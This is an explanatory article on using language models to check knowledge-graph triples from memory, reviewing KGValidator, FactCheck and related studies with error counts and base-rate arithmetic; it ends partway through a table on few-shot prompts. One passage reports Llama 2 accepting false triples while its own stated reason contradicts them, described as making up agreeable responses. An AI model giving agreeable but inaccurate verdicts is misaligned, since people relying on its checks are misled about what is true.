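# Checking machine-generated facts against a language model's own knowledge

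## How a language model checks a fact from memory

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what text comes next, and it learns many facts in the process. Researchers call these facts its parametric knowledge because they are stored in the model's parameters, or weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In a closed-book check, someone asks the model whether a proposed fact is true, and the model must answer from this knowledge alone, without a search engine, documents or a database.

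The proposed facts usually come as triples, which consist of a subject, a relation and an object, as in (Paris, capital of, France). A knowledge graph, or knowledge base, is a database of triples. Wikidata, a free knowledge graph that volunteers edit, assigns an identifier to every entity and relation. *KGValidator* (Boylan, Mangla and colleagues, 2024) uses the example "Douglas Adams, profession, writer", which becomes Q42, P106, Q36180. Web search, shopping recommendations and conversational agents all draw on such graphs, so a wrong triple can end up in any of them.

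Interest in the check has grown because language models now generate triples by the million. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) presents a knowledge base of 38.4 million triples about 1.6 million entities, all from a model's memory. The model was GPT-5.1, according to the companion paper on the method, *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026). An earlier version, *GPTKB v1.5* (2025), holds 100 million triples from GPT-4.1.

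There are too many facts for people to check by hand. Gao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Knowledge Graph Accuracy Evaluation*, timed annotators on facts about films and found that they took about 45 seconds to identify the entity a triple was about and another 25 to verify the fact. One batch of 174 triples, each about a different entity, took 3.53 hours. At those rates, checking GPTKB 2.0 would take one person about 287,000 hours, or roughly 140 years of full-time work, even if they checked all the facts about each entity together. Expert review can take longer. Shami, Marchesin and Silvello (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Knowledge Graph Validation*, put it at up to several minutes per fact, since experts often consult more than one source.

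Letting the model search the web is the obvious alternative, but it is slower and can introduce errors. Shami and colleagues tested four small open models from 2023 and 2024 on the FactCheck benchmark. A plain verdict from memory took 0.17 to 0.37 seconds per fact. With retrieved documents in the prompt, it took 1.6 to 2.9 seconds, not counting the roughly six minutes per fact spent collecting the web pages beforehand. They also had to exclude Wikipedia pages when checking facts that came from Wikipedia, because the check would otherwise have been circular. Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026) point out in *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval* that noisy or irrelevant passages can cause missed errors and false alarms, and that retrieval-based methods prioritize the retrieved text over what the model already knows.

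### One triple, step by step

The usual first step is to turn the triple into a sentence, because graphs store relations and names in forms meant for machines, with run-together words, underscores and web-address prefixes. For example, (Michael Jordan, wasBornIn, New York) becomes "Michael Jordan was born in New York." Shami and colleagues have a language model do the rewriting, because every graph has its own conventions and many relation names are ungrammatical in a sentence. Boylan and colleagues skip this step and put the three parts in the prompt, labeled subject, relation and object.

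Rewriting a triple as a sentence can change the fact. Cui (2026), in *Bridging Structure and Semantics*, used UniLM, a 2019 text generator, to write sentences from triples. UniLM turned a triple recording MC Hammer's Grammy nomination into a sentence stating that he won the award for Album of the Year. A checker given only that sentence would judge a different fact.

Ambiguous names also make checking harder. The triple about Michael Jordan is true of the basketball player but false of the computer scientist. Gao and colleagues gave their human annotators extra information about each subject for this reason, but a bare prompt contains only the name, so the model has to resolve the name to one of the two men.

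The model then receives a prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains the question and no worked examples, while a few-shot prompt first gives a handful of facts with the correct verdicts. In their zero-shot prompt, Boylan and colleagues first tell the model to use its "vast knowledge of the world", then list things to consider, including the meaning of key terms, factual validity and possible synonyms, and end with the triple. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness in the model's choice of words, to zero.

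Finally, a program extracts the verdict from the model's reply. Boylan and colleagues require a reply with fixed fields, one for a reason and one for the verdict, which must be True, False or "Not enough information to say". If a reply does not fit the required format, software can send the question again. Shami and colleagues also do this in one of their set-ups, and mark a response as invalid if it keeps failing.

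How often a model picks the third option depends partly on the instructions. Boylan and colleagues tell it to "try to use your common sense" when the context has too little information, which presumably pushes it towards a verdict. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) asked Llama 3.1, a 2024 model, to verify claims directly, and it labelled nearly half of them "Not Enough Evidence". Some checks return a number between 0 and 1 instead of a word, and how far to trust that number depends on how well calibrated it is.

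### Two tasks that look similar

A closed-book check is meant to test whether a triple is factually correct, while checking it against a document tests whether the document supports it. *TripleGrader* (2026) describes a web platform where annotators read the sentence from which a program extracted a triple and judge whether the sentence states the relationship accurately and completely. A false triple can pass if the sentence is mistaken, and a true triple fails if the sentence does not state it. Vazhentsev and colleagues distinguish this faithfulness to the evidence from factual correctness.

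In the other task, the model must produce the answer itself. In *REAP* (2026), a system for building knowledge bases from a model's memory, the model gets a subject and a relation and must supply every matching object, or an empty set if there is none. This is harder because the model isn't given an answer to check. A model may recognise a fact that it fails to recall, and Shami and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models were better at verifying given information than at generating it.

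The model that produced a fact (the generator) and the model that judges it (the checker) can be different models or the same one. If they are the same, the checker can repeat the generator's mistakes. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* warns that the facts in GPTKB 2.0 include the underlying model's outdated information and errors. If that model then checks the facts from memory, it relies on the same weights that held the mistakes, so its agreement is weak evidence. Any checker working from memory also lacks information about events after its training.

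### Counting the errors

A checker makes a false acceptance when it marks a false statement as true, and a false rejection when it marks a true statement as false. Boylan and colleagues report a clear false acceptance by Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model. Given the triple that the magician Ricky Jay's gender is female, the model returned "true", along with a written explanation that he identifies as male.

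Researchers summarise these errors with precision and recall, and they compute both separately for each class. For the class "true", precision is the share of facts the checker calls true that really are true, and recall is the share of all true facts that it calls true. For the class "false", precision is the share of facts it calls false that really are false, and recall is the share of all false facts that it catches. F1 combines the two:

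F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 gives more weight to the lower of precision and recall. A checker with perfect precision and a recall of 0.1 has an F1 of only 0.18.

Scoring the true and false classes separately matters because most real graphs have many more facts in one class than the other. On a graph where 90% of the facts are true, a program that always answers "true" is right 90% of the time and has an F1 of 0.95 for the true class. But it catches no false facts, so its F1 for the false class is zero.

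Measuring how well a model checks facts requires statements known to be false, which researchers usually make by swapping one part of a true triple. For example, (Paris, capital of, France) becomes (Paris, capital of, Italy). This is easy to do, but the swap can produce a statement that happens to be true. Cui removes swapped triples that already appear in the graph, but warns that absence from a graph does not prove a statement false, since graphs are incomplete. Swaps can also produce triples that are too easy to reject. One of Cui's false triples has a person, the film producer Bruce Cohen, as the subject of a relation about where films were released. Rejecting it takes almost no knowledge of Cohen, and the classifier gave it a score of 0.0000003. More careful tests replace an entity only with another of the same type, such as one city with another.

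### What a verdict is worth

Suppose a checker accepts a fact. How likely is the fact to be true? That depends on the checker and also on the base rate, the share of facts that were true before anyone checked them. Write b for the base rate, s for the share of true facts that the checker accepts, and c for the share of false facts that it rejects. True facts that get through make up bs of the whole, and false facts that get through make up (1 − b)(1 − c). The share of accepted facts that are true is therefore

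bs / (bs + (1 − b)(1 − c))

This example uses 1,000 facts and assumes b = 0.9, s = 0.8 and c = 0.88. The base rate is realistic, because human judges found 94.5% of a sample from GPTKB 2.0 true, and about 75% for *GPTKB v1.5*.

| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True facts | 720 | 180 | 900 |
| False facts | 12 | 88 | 100 |
| Total | 732 | 268 | 1,000 |

Of the 732 accepted facts, 98.4% are true, up from 90% before checking. The number of errors falls from 100 to 12, but the checker also rejects 180 true facts. Only 88 of the 268 rejected facts are false, so deleting them all would discard about two true facts for every false one. The checker catches 88% of the false facts, yet its F1 is only 0.48 for the false class, compared with 0.88 for the true class. This is because true facts outnumber false ones nine to one, so the checker rejects more true facts than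 false ones even though it accepts most of the true ones. Its overall accuracy is 80.8%, lower than the 90% achieved by accepting everything, although the accepted facts contain a much smaller share of errors than the original set.

With the same checker and a base rate of 0.5, 87% of the accepted facts would be true and 81% of the rejected ones would be false. So a rejection can be good evidence of an error in a graph with many false facts but poor evidence in a graph with few. If the checker can also abstain, the formula for accepted facts still works as long as 1 − c is the share of false facts it accepts.

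The assumed s and c are generous. *LLMs as Stratification Signals for KG Accuracy Evaluation* (Marchesin, Ceccarello and Silvello, 2026) reports both for four open models from 2024 and early 2025, which worked from memory with six examples in the prompt. Two of the knowledge graphs, NELL (sports facts) and DBpedia (facts from Wikipedia), contain errors that human annotators found. FactBench's false facts are true ones that were deliberately altered. Each cell gives s, then c.

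| Model | NELL (91% true) | DBpedia (85% true) | FactBench (28% true) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Command R | 0.88 / 0.57 | 0.62 / 0.71 | 0.78 / 0.82 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.82 / 0.65 | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.69 / 0.94 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.91 / 0.43 | 0.75 / 0.43 | 0.70 / 0.77 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.72 / 0.78 | 0.52 / 0.72 | 0.46 / 0.93 |

All four models reject a larger share of the false facts on FactBench than on either of the other graphs. This may be because FactBench's manufactured errors are easier to spot than natural ones, but the graphs also differ in subject matter, which could explain the gap.

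Applying the formula to these rates gives the same pattern as the worked example, but weaker. On DBpedia, keeping only the facts DeepSeek-V3 accepts would raise the share that are true from 85% to about 94%, but would discard nearly half of the true facts. With any of the models, only 21% to 32% of the facts rejected on NELL and DBpedia would be false. On FactBench, where most facts are false, the figure is 82% to 91%.

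The share of facts a model accepts can be far from the share that are true. It is too low an estimate of a graph's accuracy when false rejections outnumber false acceptances, and too high in the reverse case. In the worked example, the model accepts 73% of the facts in a graph that is 90% true. DeepSeek-V3's rates on DBpedia imply that it accepted about 47% of the facts, although 85% are true. Marchesin and colleagues found that such estimates missed the true accuracy by up to 45%. Marchesin, Silvello and Alonso (2024), in *Utility-Oriented Knowledge Graph Accuracy Estimation with Limited Annotations*, found that language models tended to overestimate a graph's accuracy.

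The 2026 study by Marchesin and colleagues uses the models' verdicts only to sort the entities in a graph into groups of similar apparent accuracy. People then check a sample from each group, and the final estimate uses only the human labels. On real graphs, this cut the cost of human checking by 11% to 54% compared with sampling that didn't use the models.

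## KGValidator: GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with and without search

KGValidator is an early system for checking triples with chat models. Boylan and colleagues built it at the software company Quantexa and described it in 2024. They wanted a better way to grade programs that propose new triples for a knowledge graph. The usual method counts any proposal missing from a list of known facts as wrong, so a program that correctly names a James Joyce novel loses marks if the list omits it. KGValidator instead asks a language model whether each proposal is correct. Triples that pass can go straight into the graph, and people can review the rest.

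The experiment used three models that are now old: OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 and gpt-4-0125-preview, and a compressed version of Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. It is still useful because it tested the same models on the same datasets with and without search, and because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made mostly opposite kinds of error.

Boylan and colleagues took only 150 triples from each of five datasets to stay within OpenAI's cost and rate limits. FB15K-237N comes from Freebase, a general-knowledge graph, while Wiki27K and CoDeX-S come from Wikidata. WN18RR comes from WordNet, a database of English words and the relations between their meanings. UMLS is a medical ontology, a formal scheme of categories and the possible relations between them.

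KGValidator used one generic prompt throughout to avoid fitting the wording to the test datasets. The prompt is rather lenient. It asks the model to allow for "multiple valid perspectives" and to "recognize a range of correct answers" where the context permits. The model could answer True, False or "Not enough information to say", and had to give a reason each time.

### Results from memory

Boylan and colleagues do not give the number of true and false triples in each sample. A split of 75 true and 75 false reproduces the precision, recall and accuracy of all ten memory-only results for the two GPT models, so the counts below are based on that split.

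| Dataset | GPT-3.5: true facts accepted | GPT-3.5: false facts accepted | GPT-4: true facts accepted | GPT-4: false facts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15K-237N | 73 | 53 | 54 | 8 |
| Wiki27K | 75 | 44 | 57 | 3 |
| CoDeX-S | 73 | 67 | 61 | 9 |
| WN18RR | 73 | 61 | 69 | 1 |
| UMLS | 73 | 73 | 58 | 44 |

On FB15K-237N, GPT-3.5 had a precision of 0.58 and a recall of 0.97. It accepted nearly every true fact, but also 53 of the 75 false ones. GPT-4 had a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.72. It accepted only 8 false facts but did not accept 21 true ones. Across the four datasets other than UMLS, GPT-4 accepted 7% of the false facts and did not accept 20% of the true ones.

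Boylan and colleagues also do not explain how they scored "Not enough information to say". The figures are consistent with counting every verdict except True as a rejection. If they had dropped those replies, or marked them all as errors, the three measures would probably no longer match an even split, unless the models rarely gave that answer. So some of GPT-4's 21 false rejections may be cases where it declined to judge. *Evaluating the Factuality of Large Language Models using Large-Scale Knowledge Graphs* (2024), which tested language models on triples from DBpedia, avoids the problem by counting "I don't know" separately. Later systems treat abstention as a design choice.

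In a system like KGValidator, GPT-3.5's errors are more harmful than GPT-4's, because a wrongly accepted triple enters the graph without review, while a wrongly rejected one takes someone only a few minutes to check. If 90% of the incoming triples are true and the FB15K-237N rates hold, GPT-3.5 would raise the share of true facts among accepted triples only to about 92.5%. GPT-4 would raise it to about 98.4%, but would send 28% of the true facts to reviewers.

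Llama 2 was worse than either. It accepted essentially all the true facts in the three datasets it was tested on (FB15K-237N, CoDeX-S and Wiki27K) and nearly all the false ones, so its accuracy was between 0.50 and 0.58. In one example, it accepted a triple giving the actor Edward Norton's profession as record producer, on the grounds that he had produced films.

### Ignorance or agreeableness

Boylan and colleagues connect the model's acceptance of almost everything to earlier findings that language models recall obscure facts poorly. Poor recall can't be the whole explanation, because a model that can't recall a fact could just as well reject it or choose the third answer. In the Ricky Jay case, Llama 2 gave the right gender in its reason and still accepted the wrong one. Boylan and colleagues describe this behaviour as making up agreeable responses. The order of the reply may also have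 contributed. In both of the Llama 2 replies they print, the verdict comes before the reason, and if the model wrote them in that order, the reason could not have affected the verdict.

*Making Large Language Models Perform Better in Knowledge Graph Completion* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) provides better evidence, from a larger test of GPT-3.5 on the same datasets. It used the full test set of FB15K-237N, with 8,226 true and 8,226 false triples, and a prompt that called for a plain true or false. GPT-3.5 had a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.24, which means it accepted about 300 of the false triples and rejected about 6,250 of the true ones.

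GPT-3.5 accepted 71% of the false facts in one study and 4% in the other, a difference far too large to be sampling error. Its accuracy was similar in both, at 0.63 and 0.60. The two teams probably used different versions of GPT-3.5, so the prompt may not explain the whole difference. But a model's tendency to answer "true" is clearly different from its knowledge, and a test with a single prompt measures both at once.

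Zhang and colleagues saw the opposite bias in Alpaca, a small 2023 model built on Meta's LLaMA, which accepted 97% of the true facts in FB15K-237N and 85% of the false ones. They concluded that models without task-specific training tend to lean towards calling everything right or everything wrong. *Exploring Large Language Models for Knowledge Graph Completion* (2023) also reports an early case of abstention, in which ChatGPT replied that it did not have enough information to confirm whether Everett T. Moore was a librarian.

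### What search added

KGValidator can also give the model text retrieved by a search. In the Wikidata set-up, a program searches Wikidata for the subject's name and takes the top result. It removes the links to outside databases, splits the remaining text into chunks and gives the model the chunks closest in meaning to the triple. If the search finds nothing, the model uses its own knowledge. In the web set-up, the program searches DuckDuckGo for the triple itself and processes the top results in the same way.

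The table gives accuracy, with GPT-3.5 first and GPT-4 second.

| Dataset | Memory only | Wikidata | Web | Wikidata and web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15K-237N | 0.63 / 0.81 | 0.76 / 0.78 | 0.79 / 0.83 | 0.82 / 0.83 |
| Wiki27K | 0.71 / 0.86 | 0.74 / 0.86 | 0.81 / 0.85 | 0.81 / 0.89 |
| CoDeX-S | 0.54 / 0.85 | 0.87 / 0.90 | 0.77 / 0.85 | 0.91 / 0.89 |
| WN18RR | 0.58 / 0.95 | 0.56 / 0.95 | 0.74 / 0.95 | 0.76 / 0.94 |
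| UMLS | 0.50 / 0.59 | 0.52 / 0.64 | 0.53 / 0.62 | 0.50 / 0.57 |

GPT-3.5 gained the most. With both sources, its accuracy on CoDeX-S rose from 0.54 to 0.91, entirely because it rejected more false facts. It accepted 73 of the 75 true facts either way, while the number of false facts it accepted fell from 67 to 11. Some of this gain may be circular, since CoDeX-S comes from Wikidata and the model could often read the entry behind the triple. Boylan and colleagues describe no safeguard like the one Shami and colleagues used. Circularity doesn't guarantee a large gain, though. Wiki27K also comes from Wikidata, but the Wikidata set-up raised GPT-3.5's accuracy there only from 0.71 to 0.74.

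Search helped GPT-4 much less. On FB15K-237N, web search raised its accuracy from 0.81 to 0.83, a difference of three triples. Wikidata alone lowered it to 0.78, and Wikipedia and Wikidata together lowered it to 0.76. With those two sources combined, GPT-4 accepted 44 true facts, ten fewer than from memory. Perhaps the retrieved text often didn't mention the fact and GPT-4 took the omission as a reason not to accept it, but Boylan and colleagues do not analyse these cases. Search also lowered Llama 2's accuracy on FB15K-237N, from 0.58 to between 0.50 and 0.56.

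The simple searches may have limited the results. A lookup by name alone can return the wrong Michael Jordan, and a triple works poorly as a search query. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* compares three models from 2025 and 2026 as judges of GPTKB 2.0's triples, all with access to search. Llama 4 Scout, which used fixed query templates, labeled 19.9% of the triples false. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote their own queries and labeled 1.7% and 1.4% false, close to the 1% to 2% that human annotators found. The paper attributes the difference to the custom queries, but the models also differed, so the comparison can't separate the two causes.

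### Triples that need their schema

No set-up worked well on UMLS. GPT-4 scored 0.59 from memory and at best 0.64 with search. With only 150 triples, a score of 0.59 is only just distinguishable from guessing. Boylan and colleagues give the example of ("age_group", "performs", "social_behavior"), which the dataset counts as true. It is odd as an English sentence, and it's hard to say what would make it true or false.

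The benchmark uses the top layer of the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), an ontology that belongs to the US National Library of Medicine. According to the library's *Semantic Network* documentation (2009), this layer has 135 broad categories and 54 relations. The benchmark's 135 entities are these categories. "Age group" covers adolescents and premature infants, among others. The triple records that the ontology's editors allow the relation "performs" between "age group" and "social behavior".

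A relation between two categories need not hold between particular members of them. The National Library of Medicine's *Semantic Relationships at the Concept Level* gives the example of "Clinical Drug causes Disease or Syndrome", which is valid in the network even though aspirin does not cause cancer. A model that tests such a triple using particular drugs and diseases as examples can find support for either verdict.

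Categories also inherit relations from broader ones. In the network, anatomical abnormalities affect organisms. An acquired abnormality is a kind of anatomical abnormality and an alga is a kind of organism, so the network also lists "Acquired Abnormality affects Alga" as valid. Its examples of acquired abnormalities include hemorrhoids and hernias. A model with sound medical knowledge would have good reason to reject that triple, but its answer would be scored as wrong.

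Sometimes the editors block the inheritance. By the general rule, "mental process" would be a "process of" plants, but the editors ruled this out because plants are not sentient. In other cases they define a relation for two categories and withhold it from everything below them. Boylan and colleagues cite another triple, ("research_device", "causes", "anatomical_abnormality"). Whether it counts as true also depends on what the editors recorded for research devices or for a broader category above them, so a web search about laboratory equipment won't settle it.

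The conventions are regular enough for a program to learn from examples. Zhang and colleagues trained RotatE, a method that represents each entity and relation as a set of numbers, on 5,216 UMLS triples. Although it used no medical text, it correctly classified 92% of 1,322 test triples, compared with 68% for GPT-3.5.

On WN18RR, GPT-4 reached 0.95 using only its own knowledge, and web search raised GPT-3.5 from 0.58 to 0.74. These results don't support Boylan and colleagues' grouping of WN18RR with UMLS as a dataset whose ambiguous triples make search ineffective. WordNet's relations connect the meanings of ordinary English words, which are common in a language model's training data and which web pages may well explain.

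One remedy is to include the schema in the prompt. *GraphMERT* (2025), which builds medical knowledge graphs from text, has its judge check whether the source supports a triple and whether the triple uses the relation correctly. For "part_of", the rule is that every instance of the part must belong to some instance of the whole. Definitions like this would probably help with age groups and social behavior, but they would not help with plants and mental processes unless the prompt also listed the exceptions.

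### Small samples and later work

With 150 triples, an accuracy of 0.81 has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way, so GPT-3.5's large gains from search are real, but most of GPT-4's changes could be chance. One Llama 2 result is puzzling. With web search on Wiki27K, the model has a recall of 1.0 and a precision of 0.46, but a model that accepts every true fact in an evenly split sample can't have a precision below 0.5. Some triples may have dropped out of the count. Outsiders can't easily check this because Quantexa did not release the code, although the paper prints the prompt and the reply format. FactCheck, with 13,530 facts, is a much larger test and uses somewhat newer models.

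Later work on these datasets has mostly trained models on the graph instead of testing their existing knowledge. *ReaLM* (2025), which adds information about the graph's structure to a language model, reaches an accuracy of 0.814 on FB15K-237N. GPT-4 had scored about the same without search, though on far fewer triples. In *Beyond Prefixes*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a system built on Alpaca and compared it with other methods on UMLS, CoDeX-S and FB15K-237N. Their comparison model without training on the graph was still GPT-3.5, with the same scores that Zhang and colleagues had published two years earlier. Neither paper therefore shows how well a current chat model would do on these triples using only its own knowledge.

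Some longer pipelines still use the prompted check as one step. *OMNIA* (Ieng, Sahri and colleagues, 2026) generates candidate triples by analogy: if two drugs share one relation, a fact about the first becomes a candidate fact about the second. A filter trained on the graph discards the clearly wrong candidates, and a language model judges the rest, in one variant with no examples or retrieved text. Filtering first saves money, but the false triples that reach the model are the plausible ones, presumably harder to reject than many of those in a standard test set.

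## FactCheck: 13,530 facts from three knowledge graphs

KGValidator's results came from samples of 150 triples. FactCheck is about 90 times larger, and its three datasets have very different base rates, which makes it easier to distinguish the effect of the checker's quality from that of the graph's make-up. Shami and colleagues published it in February 2026 with results for five small models from 2023 and 2024. Four are open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Gemma 2, Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B), and the fifth is OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. They conclude that such models are not yet reliable enough to validate real knowledge graphs. The data support this conclusion, but they don't support all of the paper's explanations.

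### The facts and the prompts

FactBench has 2,800 facts covering ten relations, and 54% of them are true. The true facts come from DBpedia and Freebase. Its makers produced the false ones by replacing the subject, the object, the relation or several of these. The YAGO dataset has 1,386 facts from a graph built on Wikipedia and WordNet, and crowdworkers judged 99% of them true. The DBpedia dataset is the largest and most varied, with 9,344 facts covering 1,092 relations. Human annotators judged 85% of its facts true.

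Some of the DBpedia triples are unsuitable for a closed-book check. Segala (2024), in *Large Language Models as Knowledge Graph Accuracy Estimators*, lists "thumbnail", "depiction" and "homepage" among the relations on which models had the most trouble answering in the required form. Other triples have an entire paragraph as their object.

Segala wrote this master's thesis at the University of Padua under two of FactCheck's authors. Its F1 scores for the four open models match FactCheck's to two decimal places. The thesis also gives precision and recall to four decimal places and the exact number of true and false facts in each dataset, which is enough to calculate how many facts each open model accepted.

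The direct prompt asks whether a fact is true. The structured prompt adds instructions to answer in English, rely on internal knowledge, keep to the required format and avoid spreading incorrect information. If the reply has the wrong format, a program asks again, up to three more times. A third prompt adds a few example triples with their correct verdicts to the structured prompt. All three prompts ask for true or false, without offering "I don't know" as an option. Segala noticed that when a model needed more than one attempt, it usually ended up answering "false", so a few of the "false" verdicts may mean that the model didn't know.

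For the retrieval runs, Gemma 2 writes up to ten questions about each fact. A program sends Google the fact and the three most relevant questions, picks the ten most relevant pages from the results, and gives the model passages from them.

### The published scores

Each cell gives F1 for true facts, then F1 for false facts.

| Dataset and model | Direct | Structured | With examples | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
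| FactBench, Gemma 2 | 0.75 / 0.74 | 0.73 / 0.73 | 0.79 / 0.76 | 0.91 / 0.89 |
| FactBench, Qwen2.5 | 0.55 / 0.71 | 0.51 / 0.70 | 0.74 / 0.73 | 0.89 / 0.85 |
| FactBench, Llama 3.1 | 0.73 / 0.74 | 0.52 / 0.70 | 0.75 / 0.72 | 0.83 / 0.80 |
| FactBench, Mistral | 0.68 / 0.73 | 0.77 / 0.72 | 0.81 / 0.73 | 0.87 / 0.82 |
| FactBench, GPT-4o mini | 0.52 / 0.72 | 0.48 / 0.71 | 0.49 / 0.71 | 0.91 / 0.90 |
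| YAGO, Gemma 2 | 0.82 / 0.02 | 0.88 / 0.03 | 0.92 / 0.02 | 0.92 / 0.03 |
| YAGO, Qwen2.5 | 0.42 / 0.02 | 0.53 / 0.02 | 0.72 / 0.03 | 0.92 / 0.03 |
| YAGO, Llama 3.1 | 0.71 / 0.02 | 0.52 / 0.02 | 0.83 / 0.02 | 0.91 / 0.02 |
| YAGO, Mistral | 0.59 / 0.01 | 0.75 / 0.02 | 0.90 / 0.01 | 0.96 / 0.02 |
| YAGO, GPT-4o mini | 0.48 / 0.02 | 0.51 / 0.02 | 0.53 / 0.02 | 0.89 / 0.02 |
| DBpedia, Gemma 2 | 0.85 / 0.36 | 0.81 / 0.37 | 0.85 / 0.35 | 0.79 / 0.38 |
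| DBpedia, Qwen2.5 | 0.63 / 0.33 | 0.63 / 0.33 | 0.78 / 0.36 | 0.82 / 0.39 |
| DBpedia, Llama 3.1 | 0.81 / 0.29 | 0.53 / 0.31 | 0.69 / 0.32 | 0.74 / 0.33 |
| DBpedia, Mistral | 0.79 / 0.34 | 0.87 / 0.23 | 0.89 / 0.20 | 0.82 / 0.38 |
| DBpedia, GPT-4o mini | 0.56 / 0.31 | 0.48 / 0.31 | 0.36 / 0.30 | 0.75 / 0.37 |

Shami and colleagues compare these scores with random guessing, which they put at about 0.62 for true facts and 0.29 for false ones. Those are the scores of a coin flip on all 13,530 facts together, 80% of which are true. On the individual datasets, a coin flip scores 0.52 and 0.48 on FactBench, 0.63 and 0.23 on DBpedia, and 0.66 and 0.02 on YAGO.

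Several closed-book runs score below a coin flip on true facts, but a low score can mean only that a model rarely says "true". A program that always answers "true" would score 0.89 on the pooled facts, slightly above the benchmark's best run (0.88, from Mistral with examples). The counts of accepted facts are therefore more informative than these scores. Shami and colleagues take the low scores as a sign that a poor method can make a model's reasoning worse than chance.

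### What the direct prompt let through

The counts for the four open models follow from Segala's precision and recall, and all four gave a valid answer to every fact. The counts for GPT-4o mini are approximate because they are reconstructed from FactCheck's two F1 scores, which have only two decimals.

| Model | FactBench: true accepted (of 1,500) | FactBench: false accepted (of 1,300) | DBpedia: true accepted (of 7,949) | DBpedia: false accepted (of 1,395) | YAGO: true accepted (of 1,375) | YAGO: false accepted (of 11) |
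|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 1,053 | 265 | 6,370 | 736 | 963 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 | 1,014 | 251 | 5,943 | 809 | 755 | 5 |
| Mistral | 856 | 172 | 5,572 | 611 | 580 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5 | 602 | 84 | 3,791 | 312 | 369 | 1 |
| GPT-4o mini | about 540 | 5 to 49 | about 3,200 | about 270 | about 435 | 0 to 3 |

The reconstruction also assumes that GPT-4o mini gave a valid verdict on every fact. That may not be quite right, because Microsoft's Azure service, which hosted the model, blocked some facts on sensitive topics. Shami and colleagues do not explain how they scored these facts.

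On FactBench, GPT-4o mini has the lowest F1 for true facts, 0.52, the same as flipping a coin. But it accepted fewer than 50 of the false facts, while coin flips would accept about 650. Between 92% and 99% of the facts it accepted were true, compared with 80% for Gemma 2, which has the highest F1 for true facts under this prompt. Across all five models, the lower the F1 for true facts, the larger the share of accepted facts that were true.

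When the models rely on internal knowledge, Gemma 2 separates true facts from false ones better on average than GPT-4o mini. It accepted 70% of the true facts and rejected 80% of the false ones, compared with about 36% and 98% for GPT-4o mini. But GPT-4o mini is the safer filter for someone adding facts to a graph without further review. Switching to Gemma 2 would add roughly 500 more true facts and 240 more false ones. It is therefore misleading to say, as Shami and colleagues do, that open models such as Gemma 2 outperform GPT-4o mini in this setting. GPT-4 showed a similar but weaker tendency to reject facts in the KGValidator tests.

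DBpedia is harder for all the models. Gemma 2 accepted more than half of the false facts there, compared with a fifth on FactBench. The facts it accepted were 90% true, up slightly from 85% before checking. Even Qwen2.5 and GPT-4o mini reached only about 92%, while rejecting more than half of the true facts. The difference between the datasets is probably partly due to DBpedia's errors being natural, whereas FactBench's are manufactured.

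### Eleven false facts

On YAGO, no model scores above 0.03 for false facts, with any prompt or with retrieval. Shami and colleagues attribute this to a "strong model bias toward positive classifications", meaning that the models call nearly everything true.

The counts under the direct prompt do not fit that explanation. Qwen2.5 rejected 1,016 of the 1,386 facts, including 10 of the 11 false ones. Its F1 for false facts is only 0.02 because the other 1,006 facts it rejected were true, so about 1% of its rejections were correct. Gemma 2 rejected 4 of the false facts and 412 true ones, and it also scores 0.02. If it had rejected all 11 false facts and the same 412 true ones, its score would have risen only to 0.05.

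A high F1 on false facts is very hard to reach when 99% of the facts are true. A checker that caught every false fact in YAGO could wrongly reject at most 22 of the 1,375 true ones, or 1.6%, to reach an F1 of 0.5. If it wrongly rejected 10% of them, its F1 would be 0.14. If there were equal numbers of true and false facts, and the models accepted each kind at the rates they showed on YAGO, Gemma 2 would score about 0.44 on false facts and Qwen2.5 about 0.69.

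A much larger experiment by Marchesin and colleagues shows the same effect. They swapped entities in facts from a newer version of YAGO to create graphs that were 75%, 50% and 25% true, and tested four models on 50,000 facts from each. DeepSeek-V3 (685 billion parameters) rejected 99% of the false facts in all three graphs and accepted 37% or 38% of the true ones. Yet the average of its two F1 scores rose from 0.53 to 0.65 to 0.72 as the share of false facts grew. At the base rate of FactCheck's YAGO sample, a model with these rates would get an F1 score of about 0.02 on false facts, no better than Gemma 2, which missed 7 of the 11 false facts there.

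The bias explanation is partly true for the prompt with examples. With that prompt, Mistral accepted 83% of YAGO's true facts and 10 of its 11 false ones, and Gemma 2 accepted 86% of the true facts and 9 of the false ones. But 11 false facts are too few to measure how well a model detects errors. Gemma 2 caught 4 of them under the direct prompt, which is compatible with a true detection rate from about 11% to 69%. The YAGO sample can show how many true facts a checker rejects, and that number is large. A human reviewer would have to check all 416 of Gemma 2's rejections under the direct prompt to find 4 errors.

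### Do examples in the prompt help?

Shami and colleagues report that adding examples "consistently enhances performance". On FactBench, every open model gets a higher F1 for true facts with examples than with the direct prompt, but on DBpedia the result depends on the model.

| Model | Direct: true accepted | Direct: false accepted | With examples: true accepted | With examples: false accepted |
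|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 6,370 | 736 | 6,413 | 768 |
| Llama 3.1 | 5,943 | 809 | 4,472 | 456 |
| Mistral | 5,572 | 611 | 7,312 | 1,166 |
| Qwen2.5 | 3,791 | 312 | 5,389 | 522 |
| GPT-4o mini | about 3,200 | about 270 | about 1,750 | 20 to 90 |

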